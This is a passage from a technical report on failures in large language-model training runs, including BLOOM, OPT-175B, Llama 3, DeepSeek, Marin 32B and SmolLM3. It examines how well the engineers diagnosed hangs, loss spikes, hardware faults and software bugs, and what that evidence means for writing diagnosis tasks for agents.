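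It is also unclear how successful the changes that "worked" were. *Lessons learned* has a heading about how the engineers overcame divergences, but Hugging Face later called the 104B model a complete failure. Most likely, the changes let the model train longer before it diverged.

### Was FP16 to blame?

In its account of the project, Hugging Face says bluntly that nobody should train very large models in FP16. The engineers had seen the 104B failure and OPT-175B's similar trouble, and teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA had given them the same advice after training a 530-billion-parameter model. When the engineers trained BLOOM in BF16, the loss spiked only once and recovered within 200 steps.

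This is a strong case for choosing BF16, but it doesn't establish that FP16 caused the divergences, because the team changed much more than the number format between the two models. Bekman and Foreman name FP16 and training data with a lot of garbage in it as two main obstacles in the 104B run. They say that for BLOOM the team switched to BF16, cleaned up the data and added the embedding layer norm, and they credit the three changes together. They also call the smaller starting weights one of the crucial reasons for BLOOM's stability. BLOOM also had a more ordinary shape, with a ratio of hidden size to layers of about 205, and represented the position of each word differently.

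The failed attempts with the 104B model say something about FP16 too. Self-attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other, multiplies two large matrices and then scales the result down. In FP16 the product can overflow before the scaling happens. The engineers tried a version that scales each matrix down first. The mathematics is the same, because for any scaling factor *n*

$$n\,(A \cdot B) = (\sqrt{n}\,A) \cdot (\sqrt{n}\,B)$$

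but the numbers stay smaller along the way. The model still diverged. So if overflow was the cause, it must have happened somewhere else as well.

FP16 also worked for smaller models. The 13B run finished in that format despite its spikes, and BigScience used it to train the smaller versions of BLOOM, up to 7.1 billion parameters. The format may only become dangerous when a model is very large, or when something else has already made the numbers grow.

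A direct test would have been to train the 104B model in BF16 and change nothing else, but the engineers' GPUs, an older NVIDIA model, didn't support BF16. When they got newer GPUs in 2022, they had limited time on them and a bigger model to train. In its write-up of BLOOM, the team describes FP16's role in the 104B failure as a hypothesis, so a test writer who marked "FP16" as the only correct answer would be claiming more than the engineers did.

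### The 176-billion-parameter run

BLOOM's most stubborn problems came before the main training began. The program ran normally at small scale but hung under certain conditions on more than 40 nodes. The team solved this by setting `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`, which BigScience's *tr11 176B ML* lists among the settings for the run.

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Normally the main program sends the GPU an operation and continues without waiting for the result. With this setting, it waits for each operation to finish before starting the next. That should slow training a lot, but the engineers measured little or no effect, so they left the setting on for the whole run. They never found out why the program hung without it. *Debugging Software And Hardware Failures*, a guide that draws on the BLOOM run, explains that there was no time to investigate.

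The guide suggests the fault could have been a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen to finish in the wrong order. Waiting after every operation can hide such a bug, which would explain why the hang disappeared, and more nodes would give it more chances to occur. But other faults could respond to the same setting, and nobody tracked this one down. The guide also warns that the setting *causes* hangs with PyTorch 1.13 and the version of NCCL that came with it, so an answer key for this incident would have to specify the software versions.

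The guide also describes how to investigate a hang. A tool called py-spy can attach to each running process and print the line of code where it is stuck. The scheduler can run py-spy on every node at once, with a separate output file for each. In the guide's example, the process is stuck in a broadcast, a collective operation in which one GPU sends data to the others. Comparing the output files helps locate the fault, because a node whose processes have stopped at a different line stands out.

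A second hang also appeared only at 48 nodes. The engineers avoided it by splitting the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups. Hugging Face describes the split as a fix for hanging, while the team's write-up says it prevented excessive CPU memory use. Both can be true if the program stalled because it was running out of memory, though neither account makes that connection.

Two weeks into the run, the engineers found a fault that had stopped nothing and raised no error. BLOOM used tensor parallelism across four GPUs, but not for the layer norms. Each of the four GPUs kept its own copy of a layer norm's weights and biases, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. They had drifted apart. On 24 March 2022, thomasw21 (2022), in *Sync layer norm*, proposed a workaround in pull request 271 to Megatron-DeepSpeed, the training program. (A pull request is a proposed code change that other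 engineers can review.)

The workaround averages the four copies each time the model uses them. In the first version, the function that added up the copies also overwrote the stored weights with the sum, which would roughly quadruple them on every pass through the model. A test that stopped and resumed training crashed, and the reviewer, stas00, posted the error. thomasw21 traced the problem to the overwriting and made the function work on a temporary copy instead. The test then failed with a different error, which thomasw21 had expected because the first half of the test had already used up all the data. The next step was to restart the training.

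This exchange documents the bug in the workaround well, giving a symptom, a cause, a fix and a test that behaved differently afterwards. Neither engineer explains in the pull request why the layer norms drifted apart in the first place. Anything that treats the four copies differently could cause the drift, such as limiting the gradients on only one GPU. The optimizer is a plausible cause, since Hugging Face says that a DeepSpeed engineer wrote BLOOM's BF16 optimizer at the last moment and that the team had to fix various bugs in it. stas00 also called the averaging a stopgap until the team could repair the 32-bit weights, which the optimizer updates. A test writer would have to find the cause in the 176B chronicle or in a later change to the optimizer's code.

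Some of the drift may have lasted until the end of the run. In July 2022 the engineers moved BLOOM from 48 nodes to 24, which required merging the pieces of the model held by different GPUs. BigScience told users to expect a tiny change in the loss after such a merge because merging averages some of the weights. Averaging identical copies would change nothing, so at least some of the copies probably still differed.

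### Hardware failures and downtime

Once BLOOM was training, most of the problems were hardware failures. Hugging Face reports one or two GPU failures a week. The engineers saved a checkpoint every three hours, so they lost an hour and a half of training per crash on average. Their original setting would have meant about eight hours between checkpoints at full batch size, and they reconsidered it after a crash one night destroyed a few hours of work.

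One or two GPU failures a week adds up to 15 to 30 over three and a half months, with 23 to 45 hours of lost training, or less than 2% of the run. With 48 nodes, each node would have had a GPU failure every 24 to 48 weeks on average. The equivalent figure for OPT-175B was about ten weeks, but it counts every kind of restart, so hardware reliability may have differed by less than that.

Software faults were rarer than GPU failures, but each caused more downtime. The run went down several times for five to ten hours, sometimes because of a deadlock bug in PyTorch's data loader, which left processes waiting for each other forever, and sometimes because the disks were full. Four or five of these outages would have caused about as much downtime as all the GPU failures together.

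The long outages may have been partly due to how the engineers noticed problems. An hourly script checked whether the training job was running or scheduled to run, and sent an email if it was neither. This would catch a crash, but a hung job still counts as running, so a hang would have gone unnoticed until someone looked at the log. The team had people in Europe and western Canada, so somebody was usually awake, but no one carried a pager.

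According to BigScience's instructions for the person on call, the engineers still had no way to identify the broken node after a crash. The instructions suggest writing a separate log for each node, which the engineers had already proposed in the 13B chronicle the previous August.

### How well the engineers established each cause

The seven problems with a recorded history fall into three groups, depending on how far the engineers got in diagnosing them. The last column gives the evidence that would have settled each diagnosis.

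| Problem | Outcome | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13B: layer files ten times too large | Cause confirmed | None |
| 104B: repeated divergence | Symptom removed in BLOOM, cause not known | The same model trained in BF16 with nothing else changed |
| 176B: hang above 40 nodes | Symptom removed, cause not known | The stuck line in every process, and a repair that works without the setting |
| 176B: hang at 48 nodes before the optimizer groups were split | Symptom removed, cause only suggested | Memory use on each node as the program stalled |
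| 176B: layer norms drifting apart | Symptom removed, cause not given in the pull request | The first step at which the copies differed, and what the optimizer did there |
| 13B: shared-memory crash | Unexplained | Memory use on the failing node at the moment of the crash |
| 13B: loss jump at iteration 29,050 | Unexplained | Losses for every step and a working gradient norm |

The middle group is the largest. It is also the most likely to mislead a test writer, because each of its entries has a fix that looks like a diagnosis. An agent could fairly earn credit for proposing `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`, since it did stop the hang, but not for naming that setting as the root cause.

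The one confirmed cause was also the easiest to check. An engineer could save a tensor, look at the file size, then copy the tensor and save it again, without using the cluster. To see the hangs at all, the team would have needed at least 40 nodes, and it was under pressure to start training on those same nodes.

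## What do the Llama 3 and DeepSeek failure counts record?

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B is 114 pages long. For Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, Meta condensed the failures into a table with 18 rows. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published similar totals for one of its clusters, along with brief statements about how stable its training runs were. These counts cover many more failures than the logbooks do.

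### Meta's table

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, records 466 job interruptions over 54 days of the run. Meta had planned 47 of them, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for operators to change the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

| Category | Cause | Interruptions | Share as printed |
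|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Faulty GPU | 148 | 30.1% |
| GPU | HBM3 memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| GPU | SRAM memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU | System processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| GPU | Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU | Thermal interface and sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Dependency | Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Dependency | Dependency | 2 | 0.5% |
| Network | Switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance | Host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
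| Host | NIC | 7 | 1.7% |
| Host | Power supply | 3 | 0.7% |
| Host | SSD | 3 | 0.7% |
| Host | CPU | 2 | 0.5% |
| Host | System memory | 2 | 0.5% |
| Host | Server chassis | 2 | 0.5% |
| Host | IO expansion board | 2 | 0.5% |
| Unknown | NCCL watchdog timeouts | 7 | 1.7% |

HBM3 is the GPU's main memory, and SRAM is the small, fast memory on the chip itself. The system processor is a small processor inside the GPU that manages it. A NIC is a network card.

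The 18 counts add up to 419, but the printed percentages add up to only 94.9%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row, because 148 is 35.3% of 419, not 30.1%. The other 17 percentages are correct. The count of 148 is probably right, since 30.1% of 419 would be 126 cases and the rows would then add up to only 397. Dividing 148 by all 466 interruptions gives 31.8%, so that doesn't explain the printed percentage either.

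The mistake also affects the paper's main text, which puts GPU problems at 58.7% of unexpected interruptions, the sum of the six printed GPU percentages. The six counts add up to 268, so the true share is 64.0%.

The paper also attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but it doesn't list the rows included in that figure. The GPU, host and maintenance rows add up to 321 cases, or 76.6%. Adding the 35 switch and cable failures raises the share to 85.0%. Adding the seven NCCL timeouts instead gives the closest match, at 328 cases, or 78.3%. If Meta counted this way, it treated the timeouts, whose cause is unknown, as suspected hardware problems and excluded the switch and cable failures.

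The maintenance figures also don't quite match. According to the paper, automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, but there were only 47 planned interruptions in 54 days. The daily figure may include some of the 32 cases of unplanned maintenance.

GPU faults are still the most common cause of interruption in the run, but anyone who uses the table to decide how often each cause should appear in a test should start from the counts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* repeats the incorrect 30.1% and describes that row as including errors in NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, although the label in Meta's table doesn't mention NVLink. That paper is about network links that briefly drop out, and it presents the 419 interruptions as context for scale, not as a count of such events. The table can't provide that count, because a switch that died and a cable that lost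 contact for a second would both belong in the same row.

The Llama 3 cluster was considerably more reliable per node than the OPT-175B cluster. Its 2,048 nodes had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or one per node every 264 days, compared with roughly one every 70 days for OPT-175B. Llama 3 training still stopped more than four times as often because it ran on about 16 times as many nodes.

### What the table treats as a cause

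Meta labels the table a root-cause categorization, but its rows record very different kinds of things. "Power supply" and "SSD" refer to broken parts. "Host maintenance" refers to work on a server, presumably because of a problem the table omits. "NCCL watchdog timeouts" refers to an alarm, and Meta sensibly lists those seven cases under "Unknown".

The largest row, "Faulty GPU" with 148 cases, is also one of the vaguest. Faults in a GPU's memory, system processor or cooling have their own rows, so these 148 may be the cases where Meta knew which GPU to replace but not what was wrong with it. If so, the row records only the location of the fault, because the diagnosis stopped before the root cause.

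A failure can have a specific label even when its cause is only suspected. The text of the Llama 3 paper gives silent data corruption as an example of a suspected hardware problem, but the table lists its six cases in the same way as the three power supply failures.

### How Meta's engineers found faults

Meta reports that the run spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training. The 466 interruptions therefore took up less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average, including the time to restart and to repeat lost work. By comparison, a crash during BLOOM's training lost an hour and a half of progress on average, not counting the time to restart. Seventeen minutes is too short to work out why a GPU failed, so Meta probably determined many of the causes in its table after the job was running again, though the paper doesn't describe how.

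"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes the tools for finding a fault during the run in more detail. One was PyTorch's NCCL flight recorder, which records recent collective operations, including how long each took and which code called it. The record has a fixed size, so new entries overwrite the oldest. When an operation times out, the program saves the record automatically, so engineers can see what the GPUs were doing just before the job stalled. Engineers could also turn on more detailed tracing without restarting the job.

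Failures involving NVLink were particularly hard to diagnose. A GPU reads and writes another GPU's memory over NVLink much as it would its own, so if the link or the other GPU fails, the read or write often stalls without a clear error code. Meta's version of NCCL, called NCCLX, gave PyTorch access to its internal state so that the program could detect such a stall and time out. NCCLX also saved a snapshot of which transfers between GPUs had finished and which were still pending. The snapshot narrows down where the fault is, but the cause could still be a bad link, a bad GPU or the software.

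Meta used a different tool to find slow GPUs, because the delay they cause looks like slow communication and may show up on thousands of healthy GPUs. The tool picked out the most suspicious communications within selected groups of GPUs, and engineers could usually find the slow GPU by checking the top few. The paper doesn't report how many slow GPUs they found or how often the tool was wrong. The table may not include these cases at all, since a slow GPU does not stop the job by itself.

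The engineers also had to recognize normal variation. Training speed varied by 1 to 2% over each day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. An agent that saw only the afternoon's measurements might wrongly suspect a slow node.

Silent data corruption is the only numerical failure with a row in the table. Meta observed "few loss spikes" and never had to intervene to correct divergence, but it doesn't give the number of spikes. Its engineers had found several numerical problems by comparing losses from training with different parallel layouts. Splitting the work differently should make almost no difference to the result, so a clear gap suggests a fault in how the program adds up its numbers. This is a good diagnostic method, and unlike most evidence in the logbooks, it includes a comparison. The paper gives the remedy, accumulating gradients in 32-bit numbers, but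 not the losses that revealed the problems.

### The three manual cases

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that only three incidents in the 54 days required significant manual intervention and that automation handled the rest. A test writer would most want details of these three, but the paper doesn't give their dates, symptoms or causes, what the engineers did, or how long they needed. The three may not be among the 419 unexpected interruptions, since planned maintenance can also go wrong. The paper also doesn't define "significant", so the count may leave out any number of smaller interventions.

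These incidents needed manual recovery, but they weren't necessarily the hardest to diagnose, because automation can restart a job on a spare node without establishing what was wrong with the old one. Engineers may have had to step in when the cause was obvious but the restart script had failed. They may also have spent days examining a broken GPU after automation had replaced it, which would not count as an intervention in the run. The low number shows that Meta had automated much of the recovery, but it can't be used to estimate how much diagnosis was left to people.

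### DeepSeek's count of GPU errors

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 older NVIDIA GPUs (A100s) that DeepSeek used to train language models. It reports a year's count of XID errors, which are numbered fault codes from NVIDIA's driver. The totals cover all users' jobs across the cluster, so they don't describe any particular training run.

| Group | XID codes | Errors | Share |
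|---|---|---|---|
| Software causes | 13, 31, 43, 45 | 7,114 | 54.9% |
| NVLink errors | 74 | 5,521 | 42.6% |
| GPU memory errors | 63, 64, 94, 95 | 277 | 2.1% |
| Uncorrectable GPU failures | 44, 48, 61, 62, 69, 79 | 57 | 0.4% |
| GPU system processor | 119 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Total | | 12,970 | 100% |

NVLink errors were about 16 times as common as all the other hardware error codes combined. On these machines, NVLink runs through a bridge that connects two GPUs, and the paper attributes the high number of errors to the failure rate of the bridge's connectors. The engineers had found no good way to avoid the errors apart from running stress tests to find and remove hardware that keeps producing them.

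These shares aren't comparable with Meta's, because Meta counted interruptions and DeepSeek counted error codes, some of which may not have stopped anything. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* itself makes a comparison of this kind, between its 42.6% and the NVLink share on another team's cluster, which it gives as 54 of 103 failures, or 52%. But the five failure types it lists for that cluster add up to 115, because the total of 103 leaves out 12 network errors. Including them lowers the NVLink share to 47%.

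### What an error code identifies

An XID code records an error the driver detected on one GPU. NVIDIA's guide to the codes, *Xid Errors*, lists seven kinds of possible cause, including hardware faults, driver faults, errors in the user's program and overheating. It marks only one of the seven for code 48, an uncorrectable memory error, but five for code 79, a GPU that has dropped off its connection to the server. Code 13 could have any of the seven causes, though usually the user's program has read past the end of an array. NVIDIA advises treating the codes as a starting point for investigation, because corrupted memory could in theory garble any command and so produce almost any error.

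The GPU that reports an error may be healthy. When a GPU fails, its neighbour may log code 74 because the link between them went down. An agent that recommends replacing the GPU that reported the error could therefore choose the wrong one.

Some codes are consequences of an earlier event. The driver logs code 45 when it cleans up after a program that ended abruptly, perhaps because of a previous fault or because somebody pressed Control-C. Fire-Flyer had 240 of these, all in the "software causes" group. Code 63 often means that the GPU has successfully replaced a bad row of memory with a spare. It makes up 245 of the 277 memory errors, while code 64, which means that the GPU failed to record such a repair, appears only twice. Even the small number of memory errors therefore overstates how many were serious.

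Sources can define the same code differently. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* describes code 43 as an illegal memory access. NVIDIA defines it more broadly, as a software fault that forces a program to end but leaves the GPU healthy, and uses code 31 for access to an illegal address. The recommended responses also vary. For code 119, a timeout of the GPU's system processor, Lablup lists a GPU reset, while DeepSeek's engineers run a hardware test, and most of the affected GPUs then go back to the manufacturer. If a diagnosis test accepted only one of these actions, a reasonable answer would be scored as wrong.

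Some error codes have no public meaning. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined errors on H100 GPUs, the model Meta used for Llama 3, in an extension of the Delta supercomputer. Of the 112 errors it lists, 70 had code 136. NVIDIA's guide marks that code as reserved and gives no description, and the researchers could not establish its cause or effect.

The most troublesome faults may produce no error code. In some cases at DeepSeek, a GPU calculated wrongly, or its memory changed without the error-correcting code detecting it. Engineers saw the results in the training metrics, as jumps in the gradient norm, exploding losses and models that never converged. The paper gives no count of these cases. To catch such hardware early, the engineers ran a weekly check on every node that tested each byte of GPU memory, ran large matrix multiplications to look for wrong answers, and measured the links between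 GPUs. They removed any node that failed, but still found it hard to identify the root cause of a hardware failure.

### When the network links failed

Of these counts, DeepSeek's network data comes closest to a timeline. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* lists link failures on the cluster's network by date, from 19 April 2023 to 31 March 2024. It also gives monthly totals for the last six months, alongside memory errors and a few of the XID codes.

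The two lists agree for every month except October 2023, when the monthly table has 29 link failures and the dated list has only 13. The difference affects the paper's finding that link failures made up 30% of hardware faults when NVLink errors are left out. With 13 failures in October, the share over those six months falls to 26%.

Link failures happened in every month but were far from evenly spread, although the paper says they can occur randomly throughout the cluster's operation. The dated list has 213 failures in 348 days, an average of 0.6 a day. If the failures had been independent, the probability of ten or more on a given day would have been about one in a billion, but the list has that many on 28 May, 7 July and 12 July 2023. Something must have connected the failures on those days, such as a faulty switch, maintenance work, or one bad link that kept dropping out and was counted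 each time.

An engineer with the switch logs from 12 July could probably have identified the cause. The published list gives only the date and a count of 10, which is enough to show that there was a problem to diagnose.

### DeepSeek's statements about stability

The company's later papers cover loss spikes in more detail than hardware. DeepSeek called the training of V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, remarkably stable, with no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks. The run may still have had spikes that the model recovered from by itself, like the one in BLOOM's training. "Rollback" presumably means deliberately returning to an earlier checkpoint to undo a divergence, since any job that crashes also has to resume from an earlier checkpoint.

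The statement also doesn't cover hardware failures, and V3's run probably had some. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a training speed of about 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, training on the model's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 54 days, the same length as the period in Meta's table, with an eighth as many GPUs. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU, V3's run would have stopped about 52 times. DeepSeek gives no figure to compare with this estimate.

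*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* lists the hazards of intermittent link disconnections, node and GPU failures, and silent data corruption. It calls the existing defences against silent corruption insufficient because they depend on rules of thumb in the training program. It asks manufacturers to build stronger checks into the hardware and supply diagnostic tools with it, so that users can verify their own machines. Evidently, even a company that runs its own clusters lacks some of what it needs to confirm a hardware diagnosis.

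DeepSeek's next generation of models was less stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and reports "notable instability challenges" but gives no count of spikes or rollbacks. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The larger model has 384 such experts per layer and uses six for each token, plus one more that handles every token.

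Going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. The engineers noticed that the spikes consistently came with outliers (unusually large values) in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make the outliers worse. They used two remedies.

One remedy was to delay the router. At step *t*, the model processes the text with its current weights, θ*ₜ*, but chooses the experts with the weights from some steps earlier, θ*ₜ₋Δₜ*. This was meant to break the cycle in which outliers and routing made each other worse. The delay slows training by about 20%, so a program turns it on only after detecting a spike. The program then rolls training back a short way, uses the delayed router for a period and returns to normal training.

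The other remedy, clamping, limits the two sets of numbers that each expert multiplies together. DeepSeek kept one set between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10.

This is better evidence than the OPT-175B team had, because DeepSeek had tried rolling back without any other change and seen the spikes return. That suggests that the delayed router had an effect. But DeepSeek also says that clamping eliminates outliers, and that it clamped the values throughout the training of both models. If spikes always came with outliers, the delayed router should have had no spikes left to deal with. Perhaps clamping only made outliers rarer, or outliers also arose in values that weren't clamped. DeepSeek leaves open why either remedy works.

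### From counts to tasks

A test writer could use Meta's counts to decide how many tasks to write about each cause. In a test with 50 tasks, about 18 would involve a faulty GPU, nine the GPU's main memory, and six a software bug. Switches or cables and unplanned maintenance would get four each, and the remaining 13 categories would share nine. The counts would also show how well an agent could score by always blaming a faulty GPU.

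That mix would be right for Meta's cluster in 2024 but possibly no other. NVLink errors dominate the hardware codes in DeepSeek's data, but Meta's table has no row for them. Lablup notes that failure rates also depend on the operating system, driver, firmware and how hard the machines are working. A writer who combined the lists from several clusters would at least be less likely to miss a category.

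How often a failure occurs is also a poor guide to whether it deserves testing. Meta's table doesn't record how long each failure took to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues needed several hours to several days for each investigation of numerical faults in their later run, so Llama 3's six cases of silent data corruption may have taken more of the engineers' time than the 148 faulty GPUs. A test that copied the table's proportions would probably have at most one task on silent corruption.

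The larger difficulty is that a count contains no evidence to investigate. To write a task about one of those six cases, someone would have to invent the loss curve, the faulty server and the misleading clues. The task could still be useful, especially if the writer produced the evidence by causing a fault on real hardware, but it would not record what happened to Llama 3. DeepSeek's account of the V4 spikes comes closest to a usable case, since it gives a symptom, a location, one remedy that failed and two that helped. An agent would still need the logs from at least one of those spikes to have something to diagnose.

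## Which other runs left records detailed enough to use?

Several lesser-known records contain details that failure counts leave out. Most cover smaller models or clusters than Llama 3's, which can be an advantage because a fault that appears on a few GPUs takes much less compute to reproduce. Access varies a lot. One team posted its measurements during the run, and another collected 126 GB of them but cannot release the data.

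### An unstable model and six attempts to fix it

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. It used TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, instead of GPUs. The loss spiked far more often than in the project's 8-billion-parameter model. According to Marin's report on the spikes, outsiders disagreed about how much this mattered, and some said the run was doomed. But the loss recovered quickly each time, so the team kept training while it added measurements and looked for a pattern.

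The gradient norm was usually around 0.2, and much larger values often came just before a loss spike. The optimizer's updates to the weights jumped even earlier. The first three attempted fixes targeted these two warning signs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| At step 56,400, lower the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| At step 72,233, shrink any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
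| Skip such updates altogether, as the developers of the open model OLMo do | Spikes continued |
| At step 80,000, rebuild the optimizer's state, including its history of updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| At step 80,000, switch from AdamW to a newer optimizer, Muon | Spiked slightly later, then the loss began to climb |
| At step 80,000, add QK-Norm to the model | Spikes disappeared |

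The team turned to more drastic changes at step 80,000 because the loss had spiked and then settled at a higher level than before. The spike was small, so an agent that judged spikes by their height would probably have ignored it. The engineers had also accidentally turned off the limit on updates for a few thousand steps before this, which they think may have made the problem worse.

QK-Norm changes how the model decides which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. The model gives the current token a query vector *q* and each earlier token a key vector *k*, both of length *d*, and scores how well they match:

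$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the vectors grow during training, the scores grow too, and the model may attend almost entirely to a single token. QK-Norm first rescales both vectors to a standard size. Leaving aside some learned weights, this limits the score to √*d*, which is about 11 for this model because *d* is 128.

The team added QK-Norm to the checkpoint from step 80,000, kept the rest of the model, and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped but soon recovered, and no spikes appeared in the next 80,000 steps.

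The last three attempts started from the same checkpoint, and only the one with QK-Norm stayed stable, which is good evidence that QK-Norm made the difference. The gradual rise in the learning rate can't explain the result by itself, because the model trained for another 79,000 steps after the rise without trouble.

It is less clear why this model needed QK-Norm. The team concluded that the instability came from the model's attention part, not the optimizer's state. But its trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters were stable without QK-Norm, and Marin notes that Meta trained larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have been enough. The batches were also unusually large, at about 32 million tokens compared with 4 to 12 million for the 8-billion-parameter model. In Molybog and colleagues' theory, large batches make Adam more likely to become unstable. A fair answer key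 would accept QK-Norm as the remedy and leave the cause open.

The team found two more faults near the end of training. The first involved GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. With the usual prompt, the model scored 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that the training data included GSM8K's test questions. The engineers had changed their program to leave out the file containing them, but the cluster still had a stored copy from before the change.

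Contamination usually raises a score. Here, according to Marin, it lowered the score because the training copy used a different notation for calculations than the usual prompt, so the model assigned the usual notation a very low probability. The score looked much more reasonable with a prompt that matched the training copy's style, which supports this explanation. An agent that knew only the general rule might have ruled out contamination on seeing the low score.

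The second fault was in how the program shuffled its data. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text did not move. A damaged model would normally have done worse on both, so the team suspected the data. To choose the item for position *x* in a dataset of *N* items, the program calculated

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. This uses every item exactly once as long as *a* and *N* have no common factor. But if *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, the program reads items 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, so a batch comes from one small stretch of the dataset.

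The team resumed training from step 160,000 with a better shuffling method and different maths data. The shift in the loss did not recur, and the GSM8K score rose to 69.1%. Because the team changed both at once, the new maths data may account for part of the improvement. The model was also poor at MATH, a harder benchmark where the team had no reason to suspect contamination.

Outsiders can check much of this. The retrospective links each phase to a discussion on GitHub and to a page of data from the run, and the earlier report includes interactive plots. These records are useful because the written accounts don't always agree. The retrospective says that the loss recovered from the addition of QK-Norm within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps at this batch size, but the earlier report puts it at 6.5 billion, or roughly 190 steps. Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter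 model warns of minor inaccuracies because the team wrote it after the run.

Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also lists many smaller experiments, often with a discussion, measurements and a one-line conclusion. Some conclusions, such as the verdict that one learning-rate schedule "isn't terrible", are too casual for an answer key.

The record is much less useful for studying hardware faults. The early part of the run used spare TPUs that Google could reclaim at any time, and the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery from these interruptions as nearly automatic.

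Before training a later model with 129 billion parameters, the team published a prediction that its loss would be 2.252 (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A prediction like this could help engineers notice a run that is training smoothly but not as well as it should.

### A bug that showed up only in comparisons

Hugging Face had this problem with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs. For two days the loss fell normally and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But after about a trillion tokens, the model was scoring worse on benchmarks than the older SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and worse data.

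The team had already tested the changes to the model and its data, so it looked at the training software. The most obvious remaining difference from SmolLM2 was tensor parallelism. SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU, while SmolLM3 needed each layer split across two. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's settings, once with the split and once without. The split version had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

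They then compared the weights and found the bug. Both GPUs had used the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, to set the starting weights. The two parts of a split layer therefore started with related values instead of independent ones. Once each GPU had its own seed, the split and unsplit versions matched.

This diagnosis is among the best supported in any public record. The engineers reproduced the symptom in a smaller model, found a mechanism that could cause it, and saw it disappear after the repair. Their 3-billion-parameter experiments before the run had also used tensor parallelism, but the engineers probably missed the bug then because they were comparing affected models with each other.

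Hugging Face found the bug within a day of noticing the gap, but still had to restart the run. It expected a speed of 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second. This must be the speed of each GPU, because the whole cluster would have needed about 25 years to process the planned 11 trillion tokens at that rate. At the expected speed per GPU, the trillion tokens it threw away had taken about 53 hours, or 20,000 GPU-hours.

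An earlier fault in the same project is an equally good case. Training speed dropped sharply within hours of the first launch, which had not happened in tests. The drops coincided with slow disk reads. The shared storage system was running out of room for the 24-terabyte dataset and kept moving parts of it to slower storage. The engineers copied the data to disks inside each node, but smaller drops in speed continued and became sharper.

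They still suspected hardware until they saw the same drops on a single node, whichever node they chose. The remaining difference from the earlier tests was the planned length of the run. When they cut it from about 3 million steps to 32,000, the drops shrank. This led them to the data loader, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. They tried another data loader on all 48 nodes, and the drops disappeared.

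The new data loader then made the loss noisier, because it read long documents in order and a single bad file could fill a batch. The engineers fixed this by shuffling the data again before training.

Reproducing the seed bug would take only two GPUs, and reproducing the index problem would take only a single node. But a test writer couldn't simply copy the evidence from the published account. It swaps the headings on the settings for the short and long runs, so the "short" run has 3.2 million steps. The code change for the seed bug has placeholder text where the version identifiers should be, so it is probably an illustration and not the actual change.

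### Measurements from a 504-GPU cluster

Lablup's study of the cluster where the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open combines a job history with measurements from the machines. Monitoring software recorded about 750 metrics every 30 seconds for 55 days. The job history covers 224 multi-node sessions over 73 days.

The storage bottleneck shows why both were useful. Starting a job on 60 nodes should have taken minutes but took more than eight hours. The training program's logs showed only that startup was slow, and the rate at which each node was reading from storage looked normal. The program was meant to read large files from start to finish, but when the five organisations put their measurements on a single timeline, they found that the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests. With 60 nodes sending them at once, these requests overwhelmed the service that tracks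 where files are.

The teams split the data files between processes and changed how the storage system deleted files and read ahead. Startup then took less than eight minutes. The diagnosis is broadly convincing, but the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Lablup also names contention for file locks as a primary cause without explaining how it relates to the scattered requests. An answer key would need to accept both descriptions.

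Hardware failures were often hard to locate. Of the 21 that Lablup examined, an XID code identified the node and time in only 10. The other 11 included four cases of slow nodes and four with no known cause. One GPU replaced 254 bad rows of memory with spares over 55 days, at an accelerating rate, but produced no XID code before its server stopped recognizing it.

Comparing a node with the other 59 doing the same work can help diagnose a failure. When a GPU in one node dropped out, the number of interrupts the node's CPU handled every 30 seconds fell from about 300,000 to below 100,000, while the counts on the other nodes stayed level. But the fall came at the moment of the failure, so it would have helped an agent find the node, not predict the fault.

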